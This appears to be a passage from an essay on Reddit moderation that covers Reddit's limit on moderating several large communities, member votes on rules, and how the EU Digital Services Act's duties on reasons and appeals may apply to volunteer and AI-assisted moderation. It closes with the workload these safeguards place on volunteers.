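Reddit has limited how many large communities one person can run. According to *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*, the maximum is five communities with more than 100,000 visitors, with changes starting in January 2026 and enforcement in March. The Verge reports that the limit affects only 0.1 percent of active moderators. Huffman justified the limit by saying that distinct communities need distinct leaders.

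The limit could make leaving a forum more worthwhile, because moving from one big forum to another achieves little if the same person moderates both. It does nothing about an intolerant team that runs a single subreddit. It also applies only to people, not software. If thousands of subreddits use Rules Hub, the same few models will interpret "disrespectful" in all of them, even though Reddit prevents any volunteer from having nearly that much influence.

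### Votes on rules

A binding vote would give members the effective voice that Frey and Schneider want. Wikipedia comes close to this. In a submission to the British regulator Ofcom, the Wikimedia Foundation explains that people who want to change a policy on the English edition must announce the proposal on a public noticeboard and win a high level of consensus, for which a simple majority isn't enough.

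This protects a minority from new restrictions but also makes old ones hard to repeal. Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors accepted few proposals once the encyclopedia had matured. A simple majority would make restrictions easier to repeal but also easier to add, so 70 helmet supporters could vote to silence 30 opponents. The threshold should probably depend on the proposal. A subreddit could let a majority change its rules on format, require support from both sides before it restricts an opinion, and let such a restriction expire after a year unless members renew it.

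Votes also exclude people who have already left, who may include those a rule hurt most. Somebody also has to run the votes. Kiene and colleagues found that whether rules changed depended partly on how much work volunteer leaders could take on and whether members had ways to give feedback.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of these safeguards legal duties in the European Union. It regulates online services in tiers, with heavier duties for larger ones. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains the main provisions on giving reasons and handling complaints, and Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the text on terms and conditions.

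| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All providers of intermediary services | Terms that describe their restrictions and how they moderate, including the use of algorithms and human review |
| 17 | All hosting services, even very small ones | A clear and specific reason when they remove or demote content or suspend an account |
| 20 | Online platforms, except small and micro firms | A free internal appeal, open for six months, with qualified people overseeing the decisions |
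| 21 | The same platforms | Cooperation with a certified outside body that can review the decision |

A statement of reasons must include the relevant facts, the law or contract term the provider relied on, and how the user can appeal. Where relevant, it must also disclose the use of automation. Software may write the statement, but software alone can't decide an appeal under Article 20. Providers don't have to give reasons for removing deceptive high-volume advertising, or when they have no contact details for the user.

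The outside body's decision isn't binding. Husovec compares the system to second opinions that providers can't easily ignore, partly because providers have to pay if they lose. But the newspaper Dawn reported complaints from Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were often slow to take part and that YouTube was especially uncooperative. Breaches of the DSA can bring fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue, as RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) notes in its account of the Commission's preliminary findings on appeals.

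It is much less clear whether these duties apply when a volunteer removes a comment. The DSA defines content moderation as activities "undertaken by providers of intermediary services", which describes Reddit better than it does an unpaid member. ADR Center, a certified dispute body, takes a similar view of Wikipedia in *ODS Service*, saying that it can review decisions by the Wikimedia Foundation under Article 21, but not edits or blocks by the volunteer community. By analogy, it would not be able to review ordinary decisions by subreddit moderators.

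But Husovec points out that the right to reasons depends on a list of restrictions in Article 17, not on the definition of content moderation itself. The list covers content that is illegal or incompatible with the provider's terms. Reddit's site-wide policy tells users to follow each community's rules, so a lawyer could argue that somebody who breaks a subreddit's rule also breaks Reddit's terms, and one dispute body's view of Wikipedia doesn't settle that question for Reddit.

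AI moderation strengthens the argument. With Rules Hub, volunteers write the rule and choose whether the system flags or removes content, but Reddit's model interprets the rule and Reddit's software enforces it. When nobody reads a comment before it disappears, this seems closer to a company making the decision with a volunteer's permission than to a volunteer using a tool. A moderator changing a setting does not seem enough to end Reddit's duty to explain its model's judgement.

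The present arrangement could produce odd results. A volunteer with power over millions of readers on Reddit might not have to explain a moderation decision to anyone, while someone who runs a small independent server in the Fediverse, a network of separately owned social sites, may count as a hosting service and have to give every user a reason. *Taming the free*, van Rijnswou and Verboom's guide to the DSA for people who run such servers, advises them to be open about how they moderate.

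The European Commission placed Reddit in the DSA's strictest tier on 31 August 2026 because it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). Reports differ on when Reddit must comply with the tier's extra duties. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) the end of December, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) January 2027. The DSA allows four months from notification, which fits the later dates.

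Companies in this tier must assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, and consider how their moderation systems contribute to those risks. They must also give qualified researchers access to some data. Even if Article 17 does not cover individual removals by volunteers, Reddit may have to examine whether Rules Hub suppresses legitimate dissent across thousands of communities. That examination could help dissenters more than a right of appeal that few of them would use.

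### What the safeguards cost volunteers

Suppose the cycling subreddit removes 1,000 comments a month. If a moderator spends 20 seconds choosing a reason for each, that takes about five and a half hours. If writers appeal 5 percent of the removals and each appeal takes five minutes, a second moderator needs about four hours to handle them. This may be too much for two volunteers with jobs.

| Safeguard | Cost to volunteers | Communities it suits |
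|---|---|---|
| Rules that say whether opinions are restricted | An hour or two of drafting, then occasional revision | Nearly all, especially support groups and campaigns |
| Removal reasons | Small for each removal, large in total | Forums with many newcomers |
| Appeal to another moderator | Several hours a month, and at least two moderators | Debate, news and city forums |
| Guidance before posting | Mostly setting up and testing | Forums with precise rules on format |
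| Public removal statistics | Little if the platform compiles them, a lot if volunteers do | Large forums with few alternatives |
| Platform monitoring | Time spent answering questions and false alarms | Local and general forums that claim to be open to all sides |
| Limits on moderating several forums | New moderators to recruit and train | The largest subreddits |
| Member votes | Organising discussion and preventing cheating | Stable communities whose members know the rules well |

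Small communities need appeal processes that require fewer resources. A cycling subreddit with one moderator can't offer an independent appeal alone, but it could agree with another cycling subreddit to hear each other's appeals. The reviewers would know the subject and might not share the original moderator's blind spots. They would also have to learn the other subreddit's rules, so the arrangement would work best for appeals about conduct and badly for those about local conventions.

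AI could free up some of moderators' time. Abonizio and colleagues distinguish "shielding" (removing harmful content and people) from "shepherding" (coaching members and shaping the culture). Many of the moderators they studied found shepherding the most meaningful part of the work but had little time for it. If software removes spam and obvious abuse, moderators can spend the saved hours explaining decisions and hearing appeals. But if they use those hours to automate rules against "low quality" or "disrespectful" comments as well, they will have more appeals to hear and will know less about the comments under appeal.
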